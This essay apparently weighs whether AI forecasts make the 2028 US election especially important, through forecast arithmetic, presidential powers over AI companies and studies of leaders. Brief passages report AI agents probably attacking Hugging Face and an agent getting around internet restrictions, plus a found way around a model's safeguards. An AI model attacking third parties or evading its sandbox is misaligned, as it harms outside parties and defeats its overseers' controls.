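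In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, three months before the end of the next term. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on academic and programming tests. According to another reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update, the median on 4 September was February 2033, a few weeks after that term ends. The comment is weak evidence for the figure, but medians on such sites often move by a few months, and a shift that small shouldn't change anyone's view of the 2028 election.

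The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, through a panel called LEAP. LEAP sets a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's April and May survey, in which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, long after both terms end.

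Because of this assumption, the answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). Spread evenly over the six terms until then, that is a little under 7 per cent per term. The experts' median falls after the next two terms, but their answers still leave some chance for each.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between mid-2028 and 2050, but people also disagree when they share a definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and forecast the same milestone, but in April their medians were two years apart, with an election in between. In the discussion of the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that the two had not moved closer together. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

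The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. But the political argument relies on governments being able to affect what happens. If a president could delay an automated coder by three years, the date would depend partly on who won the election. For political purposes, the forecasts are therefore best read as the dates that would hold if nobody intervened.

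### From a spread of dates to a term

A forecaster who gives probabilities for at least two dates has told us enough for a rough estimate of each term's share. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that the event has happened by date $t$. The probability that it happens during a term is then

$$P(\text{term}) = F(\text{end}) - F(\text{start}).$$

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the AI Futures Project's August update, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70 and nearly 90 per cent, but he lowered both because they felt too confident. His dates don't match the terms of office, so we have to estimate the values between them, most simply by assuming that the probability rises in a straight line.

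October 2026 to January 2030 is 39 months, and 27 of them fall before January 2029. The present term therefore gets $60 \times 27/39$, or about 42 per cent. From January 2030 the probability rises by 20 points in five years, or 4 points a year, and reaches 72 per cent in January 2033. The next term therefore gets $72 - 42$, or 30 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent covers later terms and the possibility that it never happens.

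These probabilities are for an automated coder. The decisive choices might come earlier, for example if companies have to settle how to control such a system before they build it. They might also come later, when AI has spread into the economy and the armed forces. The table shows how the forecast changes in each case.

| | Choices come with the automated coder | One year before it | Two years after it |
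|---|---|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 42% | 60% | 5% |
| Next term, January 2029 to January 2033 | 30% | 16% | 59% |
| Later, or never | 28% | 24% | 36% |

Shifting the assumed timing of the choices by three years cuts the chance that they fall within the present term from 60 per cent to 5. Anyone who uses an AI forecast to argue that a particular election matters more therefore has to defend a view about when the choices come relative to the milestone, and few people who make the argument state one. In the middle column, about 18 of the 60 percentage points also represent cases where the choices have already been made, because the automated coder arrives before October 2027.

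The straight-line assumption matters less, but it still affects the result. If the chance per month instead stays constant for as long as the event has not happened, the present term gets 47 per cent and the next 27. If most of the 60 per cent falls close to 2030, the next term gets a larger share than the present one.

Halstead's forecast also shows why a median alone can mislead. The automated coder is more likely to arrive in the present term than in the next, at 42 per cent against 30, even though his median falls in the next term, in June 2029 on the straight-line assumption. A median gives the date by which the probability reaches one half, but not how that probability is spread over the time before it. Metaculus's median of October 2032 likewise implies a chance slightly above 50 per cent by January 2033, without showing how that chance is divided between the present and next terms.

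The same calculation gives a House member elected in November 2026 a 37 per cent chance of being in office when the automated coder arrives. A senator elected the same day has a 67 per cent chance, because a Senate term lasts six years. That is higher than the chance for either presidential term, but one senator has far less power than a president.

### Lead time

A term of office can matter even if the decisive choices fall outside it, because much of what a government does takes years to have an effect. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into being in 1957. President Johnson's government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but it took effect in 1970, under Nixon. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, more than a presidential term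 later. A president's appointees can also outlast the term, since Federal Reserve governors can serve for fourteen years and federal judges for life.

An action can affect the decisive choices only if it starts early enough to take effect by the time they are made. Suppose a treaty on AI takes four years from the first talks to the first inspections. If the decisive choices come in January 2031, governments would have to begin talks by January 2027, and the president now in office would be responsible for the first two years of the work. If the choices come in mid-2028, the talks needed to begin by mid-2024.

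Early dates therefore favour measures that whoever is in office can take quickly, such as orders to agencies, export licences and emergency powers. Later dates leave time for laws, new agencies and treaties, so some of the decisive term's importance shifts to the term before it. Someone who shares Lifland's median of mid-2030 may have good reason to care about the Congress elected in 2026, even though its House members' terms will probably end before the automated coder arrives.

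Elections take time to prepare for, and *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* urges readers to find or persuade candidates by the end of 2027.

A given choice falls within only one term, so the probabilities in each column of the table must add up to 100 per cent. But because of lead time, several terms can help to shape that choice, so the chances that each of them matters can total more than 100 per cent. Someone may reasonably believe that the elections of 2024, 2026 and 2028 all affect the transition, but they cannot consistently believe that each of the three resulting terms will probably contain the decisive choices.

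A drawback of acting early is that later officials will know more. MacAskill's argument from growing knowledge is about centuries, but AI changes fast enough to give it some force over a few years. Until this year, the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of the automated coder mainly from METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a programming task an AI system can complete. In August, the project gave the most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. A law written around time horizons in 2025 might already look dated.

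California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The AI Futures Project now considers it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines what a model can do. The law may still work well enough, but a legislator in 2030 would have a much better idea of which models to cover.

Officials can act early and still leave room for what they learn later. A staffed agency, a duty to report accidents, or a direct line to Beijing would be useful under many forecasts, and each would help later officials learn what is happening. Detailed technical limits are riskier to set in advance. The case for acting in the term before the transition is therefore stronger for measures that build a government's knowledge and capacity than for measures that depend on predicting what AI will look like.

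### The most important election, again

People who single out an election because of AI are making a very old kind of claim. In 1864 the New York Times wrote that the country had never had an election as important as the one approaching, and it had good reason to, since the Civil War was undecided. The American Scholar's *The Most Important Election in History* traces the phrase from 1864 to 2008. In 1924 Joseph Levenson, a New York Republican leader, called the contest between Calvin Coolidge and John W. Davis the most important since the Civil War, but few historians now give much thought to how a Davis presidency would have differed.

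Politicians from both parties have called an election the most important in decades or in their lifetime. Ronald Reagan called the 1984 election the most important in fifty years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The most important election ever*. John Kerry and John McCain both said in 2004 that the election was the most important of their lifetime, though WHYY's *The greatest post in all our lifetimes* notes that McCain was complaining about the phrase two years later. The Christian Science Monitor's *The most important election of a lifetime* reports that Newt Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi both made the claim in 2012. Donald Trump and Kamala Harris both made it in 2020, according to *The most important election (since the last election)* (Jacoby, 2020).

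Each election could be the most important yet if the stakes kept rising, despite the usual retort, repeated in Deseret News (2024), that if every election is the most important, none is. Still, past elections give us a rough base rate for momentous ones. The American Scholar's essay lists four as truly momentous, those of 1789, 1800, 1860 and 1932, or about 7 per cent of the 55 presidential elections before 2008. Another historian would choose differently, and the essay does not present its list as complete, but only a very generous list would bring the share anywhere near half.

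Voters have also become more likely to think that it matters who wins. Pew Research Center's *Voters anxiously approach an unusual election* (2020) found that 83 per cent said it "really mattered" in 2020, up from just half in 2000. Pew also asks people to place themselves on a four-point scale, but those results cannot be joined to the earlier series because the format differs. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 62 per cent of adults chose the strongest answer on this scale shortly before the 2016 election, 67 per cent in the autumn of 2020 and 66 per cent in late summer 2024.

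Pew Research Center's *In Tight Presidential Race, Voters Are Broadly Critical* (2024) reports that the figure among registered voters was 69 per cent in April 2024, down from 74 per cent in April 2020. By September 2024 Pew found it had risen to 76 per cent, about the same as in the 2020 campaign.

The large rise came before most voters had heard of chatbots, and there was no further rise in the four years in which ChatGPT appeared. So there is no sign in the polls that AI led voters to think the stakes were higher. Voters may have had other good reasons to think so, since the two parties' politicians disagree about more than they did in 2000.

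The answers also depend heavily on how committed the voter is. Pew Research Center's *Most Voters Say Harris Will Concede* (2024) reports that in October 2024, 84 per cent of Harris and Trump supporters who were certain of their choice said it really mattered who won, against 36 per cent of those who were less certain. The Angus Reid Institute (2024) found a similar pattern that July, when 82 per cent of registered voters, but only 60 per cent of the undecided, called the election one of the most important in American history. A strong feeling that an election is decisive is therefore partly a sign of having taken a side. But a weak feeling is little evidence that the stakes are low. Half the voters in 2000 saw no great difference at stake, and the winner went on to invade Iraq.

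### Being wrong nine times in ten

Suppose the decisive choices will fall in one of the next ten terms, each with a 10 per cent chance. Someone who says before every election that the coming term is the decisive one will be wrong nine times out of ten. People will stop listening long before the tenth election, but they will be mistaken to do so, because the chance rises with each term that passes without the decisive choices. After five such terms, the chance for the sixth is one in five, twice what it was at the start.

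That conclusion depends on being sure that the choices are coming. Suppose instead that they have a 50 per cent chance of never coming and a 5 per cent chance of coming in each of the ten terms. If five terms pass without them, 75 of the original 100 percentage points remain, including the 50 for "never", so the chance for the sixth term is $5/75$, or just under 7 per cent. The chance rises so little because each uneventful term makes it more likely that the choices will never come, as well as leaving fewer terms in which they could.

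A 10 per cent chance can still deserve attention. People insure their houses against fires far less likely than that, and a government that saw a one in ten chance of war in the next four years would prepare for it. But a 10 per cent chance does not justify saying "this is the one", or adopting a plan that makes sense only if that is true. The argument also depends on four other premises. If each of them has a probability of 70 per cent and the second premise has a probability of 10 per cent, the probability that all five are true is about 2.4 per cent.

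All ten elections would deserve more weight than elections in an ordinary century, but equal chances would give a donor no reason to spend everything on the first. Singling out one election requires evidence that its term is more likely than the others to include the decisive choices, or that its lead time makes it more useful.

Honest forecasters also revise their forecasts, so a revision alone doesn't show that someone is just moving the date at each election. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months after that, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. These changes are large enough to move a milestone from one side of an election to the other, but they went in both directions, and the group published its reasons,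 which included faster growth in METR's measure and new results from particular models.

The group also checks its old predictions, and in August it estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that such a specific scenario was never likely to come true in every detail. A fair test would score the probabilities that each forecaster gave, though critics sometimes treat the title as a forecast that will fail if 2027 passes quietly.

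Such a score can be quite informative after only a few terms. Suppose someone gives each new term a 60 per cent chance of containing the decisive choices, and three terms pass without them. The probability of three misses is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 per cent, if 60 per cent was right each time, and $0.9^3$, or 73 per cent, if the right figure was 10 per cent. The record is about eleven times more likely on the lower figure, so a claimant who keeps saying 60 per cent without a new argument is postponing the predicted date.

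Most people who make claims about elections never give a number, so one has to look for other signs. I would be suspicious of someone whose milestone becomes vaguer as its date approaches, whose reasons for expecting delay always stop applying at the next election, or whose forecasts move by years while their view of which election matters never changes. When Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, it moved from the term that voters will fill in 2028 to the one they filled in 2024. Anyone who had used the old date to stress the 2028 election should then have given that election less weight, unless they expected the decisive choices to come well after the coder.

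The effective altruists who saw a decent chance of critical decisions in 2025–2028 did not define "decent", so their claim is hard to score. They can still say now what they would count as a critical decision, and how much they would lower their estimate of the chance of one in the next term if none has been made by January 2029.

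## Estimate how much an office-holder can change

The third premise is that an office-holder can affect the decisive choices and that a rival would have affected them differently. People who argue for it tend to describe the president's powers and say little about the rival. For example, *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* says a president who took the danger seriously could "easily" slow AI development, and cites a 2026 post, *How the American Executive Could Control AI Companies*, for the many ways to do so legally and without Congress. Lawyers who have reviewed the statutes also find many powers, but most are partial, and courts have tested few of them on AI.

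### What a president can do without Congress

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, examines whether the government could use existing law to license the chips, training and release of the most capable models. It concludes that a complete licensing system would need new legislation, but describes over dozens of pages existing powers that could each do part of the job. The table lists the main ones and adds classification and diplomacy.

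| Power | What a president can do with it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Put safety conditions in federal contracts, or exclude a company from government work | A company can give up federal business |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send chips, model weights or unpublished software abroad | Published software is mostly exempt, and remote use of a model may not be an export |
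| Emergency economic powers | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The emergency must come largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
| Defence production | Demand information, put government orders first, allocate scarce materials | Congress must keep renewing the act, and the scope of the allocation power is unclear |
| Classification | Keep government research secret | Most private research is outside the system |
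| Diplomacy | Open talks and make informal agreements | Other governments must agree, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate |

Export controls work fastest. The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. In August 2022 Commerce used one to restrict the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Nvidia later modified its best AI chips to comply with a broader rule, and in October 2023 Commerce extended the rule to the modified chips and waived the usual thirty-day delay.

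The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is broader in theory. A president could use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety standards. The institute thought this unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. During the covid-19 pandemic the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, but never to stop a company from making something. Another part of the act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Rival AI companies could use such an agreement to slow down together. The institute's memo predates September 2025, when the act's 2019 renewal was due to expire.

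A president sets the rules for classifying information, but they cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They don't apply to an AI company's own research unless the company is working for the government. Nuclear weapons designs are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret whoever produces them. The institute ranks that act among the less promising tools for controlling AI.

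Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains why a company that tried to escape all this by leaving the country would probably fail. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a leading AI company would need to move millions. Without a vote in Congress, the president could use export controls to stop the chips and emergency powers to freeze the money.

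A president can also influence companies informally. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which officials visit the leading AI companies and unofficially ask to follow their progress. Executives would know what the government could do if they refused. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), companies were cooperating with the White House on model testing that May partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

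### What a president cannot do alone

The government would almost certainly need an act of Congress to set up a permanent licensing system or take over a company. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Redwood Research adds that the sections of the Defense Production Act that once allowed seizures have expired.

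The Constitution limits Congress as well. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how opponents could challenge restrictions on AI models and research under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because computer code can be protected speech. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, which are instructions to a computer that no human can read, but the law is unsettled.

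States have passed their own AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for federal rules that would override them. Quartz (2026) reported in May that California, New York, Illinois and Minnesota had each recently advanced or enacted AI requirements. A governor can be decisive. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one, SB 53, the next year. Since the leading American AI companies have headquarters or customers in California, a state election there may matter more for AI than many federal ones.

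Foreign governments control other parts of the industry. The Dutch government licenses exports by ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwanese factories make most of the best AI chips. Chinese companies also build powerful models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with frontier-level performance and open weights. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and an American president can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

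### What changed in January 2025

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. He also used emergency powers to propose that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. No company needed approval to train or release a model, but Republican politicians and some industry groups still questioned whether the order was legal. The Institute for Law & AI thought their public arguments were weak, but agreed that an indefinite duty to report was unusual, because earlier governments had used the same power for one-off surveys.

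Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that he replaced it three days later with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* quotes the new order's commitment to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In May 2025 his Commerce Department rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the export control list and capped chip exports country by country.

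Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI as soon as he took office, as he had promised in the campaign. His opponent, Kamala Harris, had been vice-president in the administration that issued the order and would presumably have kept it. This is strong evidence that an election can change AI policy. It is much weaker evidence that the election changed what AI companies did, because the order mainly required them to share information about tests, many of which they were already running.

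Policy then moved the other way. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. On 2 June Trump signed a new executive order. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* says the order "more or less" demanded that companies give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, though the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

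### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

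The government's role is clear, because Bloomberg published the letter four days later and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the decision. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the decision the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Institute for Law & AI had said in 2024 that the government could do this "in theory".

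The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

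The legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied it to every foreigner. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, since a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer never receives its weights. A customer or other user could still sue, and one company did on 23 June, but courts take longer to rule than an official takes to send a letter.

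9to5Mac reported that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Commerce was able to extract this agreement using a power that might have failed in court.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's framework for new models, finished in August but not published, is voluntary in name only. The administration's defenders can answer that the danger was new, that Congress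 had not acted, and that the government lifted the restrictions within weeks.

A second dispute tested the government's procurement powers. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, after the company refused to give the Pentagon open-ended authority to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covered "any person". Anthropic challenged the Washington ruling, but as Herbert Smith Freehills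 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

These events show that a president can do a great deal to an AI company in a short time, but they are much weaker evidence of what a different president would have done. The Center for American Progress, a critic of this administration, accepts that another president might have acted similarly over Mythos. It also considers Biden's rules small compared with Trump's. A voter in 2024 who expected Trump to leave the companies alone would have been right for about sixteen months and then badly wrong.

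A writer at Just Security sees the June order as a continuation of past practice rather than a change of course, because the administration has often governed through deals with powerful companies. If that is correct, a voter could have predicted the methods from Trump's record even if the policy came as a surprise.

### The September accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

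A president can bring six competitors together more easily than any of them could. But earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman had promised to match it. Some of what the companies signed would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the president contributed at most the difference between the accord and what they would have done without it.

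Companies can't negotiate for their countries, so diplomacy depends more directly on who is president. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Biden's officials had discussed AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents of both parties have now chosen to talk with China about AI, though they might differ a lot in what they would concede.

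### Why any president might matter less

AI companies themselves announced the largest slowdowns of 2026. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped further work on its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October.

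Although Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the companies slowed down. If the decisive choices are of this kind, an election may matter less than who runs the two or three leading companies. But some of the executives' caution may have come from seeing in June what the government could do to a company that refused its requests.

Competition also limits what a president will want to do. A president who slows American companies alone risks letting Chinese ones catch up, and a long ban on a popular model would hurt the industry. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted to settle the Fable dispute quickly because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in American AI. A president of either party would face this pressure. The main counterargument is that the two governments could agree to slow down together. Xi has publicly called for AI to remain under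 human control, but it is hard to know how much he would give up for that.

The parties may also converge. The post on the 2028 primaries cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety measures. The poll found that concern about AI exceeded excitement by three to one, with negligible partisan differences. If most voters in both parties want caution, both nominees have reason to promise it. The post accepts this and concludes that the real choice will come in the primaries, where candidates with quite different views compete for the same nomination. A commenter replied that AI is too low on voters' lists of concerns to decide many primary votes.

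The same author responds to doubts that a president would act at all by arguing that governments often seem passive until a danger becomes obvious and then move quickly, as they did over covid-19 in early 2020. The author adds that the American government responded to Mythos "immediately and strongly, if capriciously". Another commenter argues that a president who came to believe that AI might kill his own family would act whatever voters or lobbyists wanted.

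This reply makes the office look more powerful, but it weakens the case for caring who holds it. If any president would act once the danger was plain, the election matters mainly for what happens before that point and for how well the president acts. Timing could still be very important, because two presidents might take the same step six months apart, and six months is a long time if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. The choice of president would also matter more if the danger gave no clear warning, since only a president who was already worried would act.

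### What studies of leaders have found

Social scientists have tried to measure how much leaders matter in general. Simply comparing a country before and after a change of leader is misleading, because voters and plotters tend to remove leaders when things are going badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

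They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared each country's economic growth just before and just after. Growth changed by more than it normally does from one period to the next. They tested for a change in either direction because a bad leader may follow a good one or the reverse. By their estimate, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect for a country growing at 2 or 3 per cent.

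The effect came from autocracies. Jones and Olken detected no effect of a leader's death on growth in democracies. With so few deaths to study, they could have missed a modest effect, but they were less likely to miss one as large as in autocracies.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares assassinations of national leaders since 1875 with failed attempts. Whether a bullet kills or narrowly misses is largely a matter of luck, so the leaders who survived make a good comparison group. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The assassination of a democratic leader had no comparable effect on a country's institutions.

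Both results make sense if other people's power to say no is what limits a leader. In a democracy, a president who wants something unusual may need the agreement of legislators, judges, civil servants and eventually voters. Each can block the more extreme things that one president would do and another would not, so policy differs less from one president to the next. An autocrat faces fewer such people, so more of what he wants becomes policy.

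A crisis can weaken these limits for a while even in a democracy. The government has to decide quickly, and a president can act in hours when Congress needs months. The president also has intelligence that others lack, and judges are reluctant to overrule claims about national security. In October 1962 Kennedy made choices about Cuba that he would not have made alone in an ordinary year. But a crisis can also push different leaders towards the same decision. Almost any president would respond to an invasion of American territory. Who leads matters most when a crisis gives the leader great freedom and the right response is unclear, as it was over Cuba.

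How much of this applies to AI depends on the part of AI policy. Economic growth results from the decisions of hundreds of millions of people, so it isn't surprising that a democratic leader's death has little measurable effect on it. But a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and the president can contact all the American ones by letter. Congress has also given the executive unusually wide discretion over export controls. In the supply chain case, the appeals court found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required procedures but treated this as a harmless error. An American president therefore faces weaker limits on AI policy than on tax or healthcare policy, though the California ruling shows that some limits still work.

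Studies of leaders who died have another drawback for voters, because they compare a leader with a successor who often came from the same party or regime, while voters choose between opponents. Studies of very close elections come closer to that choice. Chance largely decides who wins a near tie, so the places a party narrowly won should otherwise resemble those it narrowly lost.

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) applied this method to the House of Representatives. It scored members' votes from 0 for the most conservative to 100 for the most liberal. Democrats who had barely won scored about 48 points higher than Republicans who had barely won. *Do Political Parties Matter?* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2009) applied the method to American mayors and found that the winner's party made no difference to the size of the city's government, how it divided its spending,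 or the city's crime rate.

A House member can vote as she likes, but a mayor has to produce results with limited money and little legal power. Residents and businesses who dislike a mayor's policies can also move to the next town. A president dealing with AI is somewhere between the two. Judging by Redwood Research's argument, AI companies cannot easily move away, so a president has more freedom than a mayor. Competition from China removes some of that freedom.

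### Estimating the difference between two candidates

The power of the office and the difference between two candidates are separate quantities, and only the second belongs in the argument for giving an election extra weight. Take one decision that might matter during the transition, such as whether to hold back a dangerous model. Let $d$ be the probability that the two candidates would decide it differently. Let $e$ be the probability that the president's decision would change what AI companies do, allowing for courts, evasion and foreign rivals. Let $n$ be the probability that nobody else, such as a company or a state, would have brought about the same result anyway. If each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold, the chance that the election changes the result is

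$$D = d \times e \times n.$$

Suppose $e$ and $n$ are both 50 per cent. A president then has a 25 per cent chance of making a difference that nobody else would have made. If the two candidates would decide the question the same way four times out of five, $d$ is 20 per cent, and the election has only a 5 per cent chance of changing the result. Someone who concludes from a long list of presidential powers that the election matters is wrongly using the 25 per cent figure instead of the 5 per cent one.

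An office-holder may face several such decisions. If there were four, and the election had an independent 5 per cent chance of changing each, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of changing at least one. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because two candidates who agree about restricting one dangerous model will probably agree about restricting the next. This brings the figure back towards 5 per cent.

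Comparing only how often each candidate would act can make $d$ look too small. Suppose one would restrict dangerous models in 80 per cent of cases and the other in 60 per cent. They must differ in at least 20 per cent of cases, but could differ in as many as 60 per cent if they would act on different occasions. Voters can count on only the 20-point gap. The other disagreements are split evenly between cases where only the first would act and cases where only the second would, so they help a voter only if the voter can predict which cases those are.

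In the Fable episode $e$ was close to 100 per cent, because Anthropic switched the models off within hours. On Sacks's account $n$ was also high, since the company had refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Estimating $d$, however, requires knowing what a President Harris would have done on hearing the same report about Fable. Her party's support for testing and the Center for American Progress's concession suggest that she might have acted too. But she might also have negotiated for longer, published the reasons, or had no earlier quarrel with Anthropic to complicate matters.

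Campaign promises are useful evidence of what a candidate will do in the first weeks, as the revocation of the 2023 order shows, but poor evidence of what they will do in a crisis two years later. Better evidence includes how the candidate behaved in earlier emergencies, who would advise them on security and technology, and whether they have ever accepted a disadvantage to their own side to reduce a risk. Anyone estimating $d$ should also write down what each candidate would do in the same specific situation, such as a company reporting that it had lost control of a model for a day. If the two descriptions are nearly the same, the election will not affect that decision much, however powerful the president is.

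## Ask whether the effects will last

In November 2016, when many Americans were treating Donald Trump's victory over Hillary Clinton as a catastrophe, the economist Robin Hanson urged them to take a longer view. In *Get A Grip; There's A Much Bigger Picture*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that policies, attitudes and lives in the United States would probably differ much less between a Trump and a Clinton presidency than they already differ between countries, or than they have changed over American history. All these differences are small compared with those across the whole history of human-like creatures and those still to come.

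Hanson conceded that taking sides between Trump and Clinton might be the best way to influence the distant future. But he thought that people who said so without asking how that future might vary, and what might affect it, were engaged in wishful thinking, because they wanted the contest they cared about to matter most. He suspected that they really wanted to stop long-term change, and that the same wish lay behind most hopes for a friendly superintelligence that would rule everyone. He may be right about their motives, but their claim could still be true.

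Hanson's comparison assumes that two presidencies differ about as much as their ordinary policies do. That assumption fails if one presidency would lead to an existential catastrophe and the other wouldn't. By his measure, Kennedy and Nixon offered Americans much the same country in 1960, but the two futures would have been vastly different if one man had started a nuclear war over Cuba and the other had not. If the war had killed everyone, it would also have eliminated all the later variation that Hanson thinks is much larger than the difference an election makes.

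He also assumes that the world will keep changing, so that later events outweigh whatever one president did. A lock-in would make this assumption false, because a small difference at that moment would persist. But his complaint that people haven't done the work stands even if extinction or lock-in is possible. Anyone who calls an election decisive has to describe a route from its result to one of those outcomes, and explain why the other result would have made that route less likely.

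The effects of even human extinction may not be permanent. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would probably rebuild civilisation. If no species on Earth did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives in this part of the universe, rather than whether anyone does. He suggests that if these replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than people usually suppose.

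### How long ordinary political choices last

Most of what a president does leads to neither extinction nor lock-in, and some of it is undone as soon as the other party takes office. In 1984 the Reagan administration stopped American aid to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion. The party in the White House has changed six times since then, most recently in 2025, and each new administration has reversed the policy. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it.

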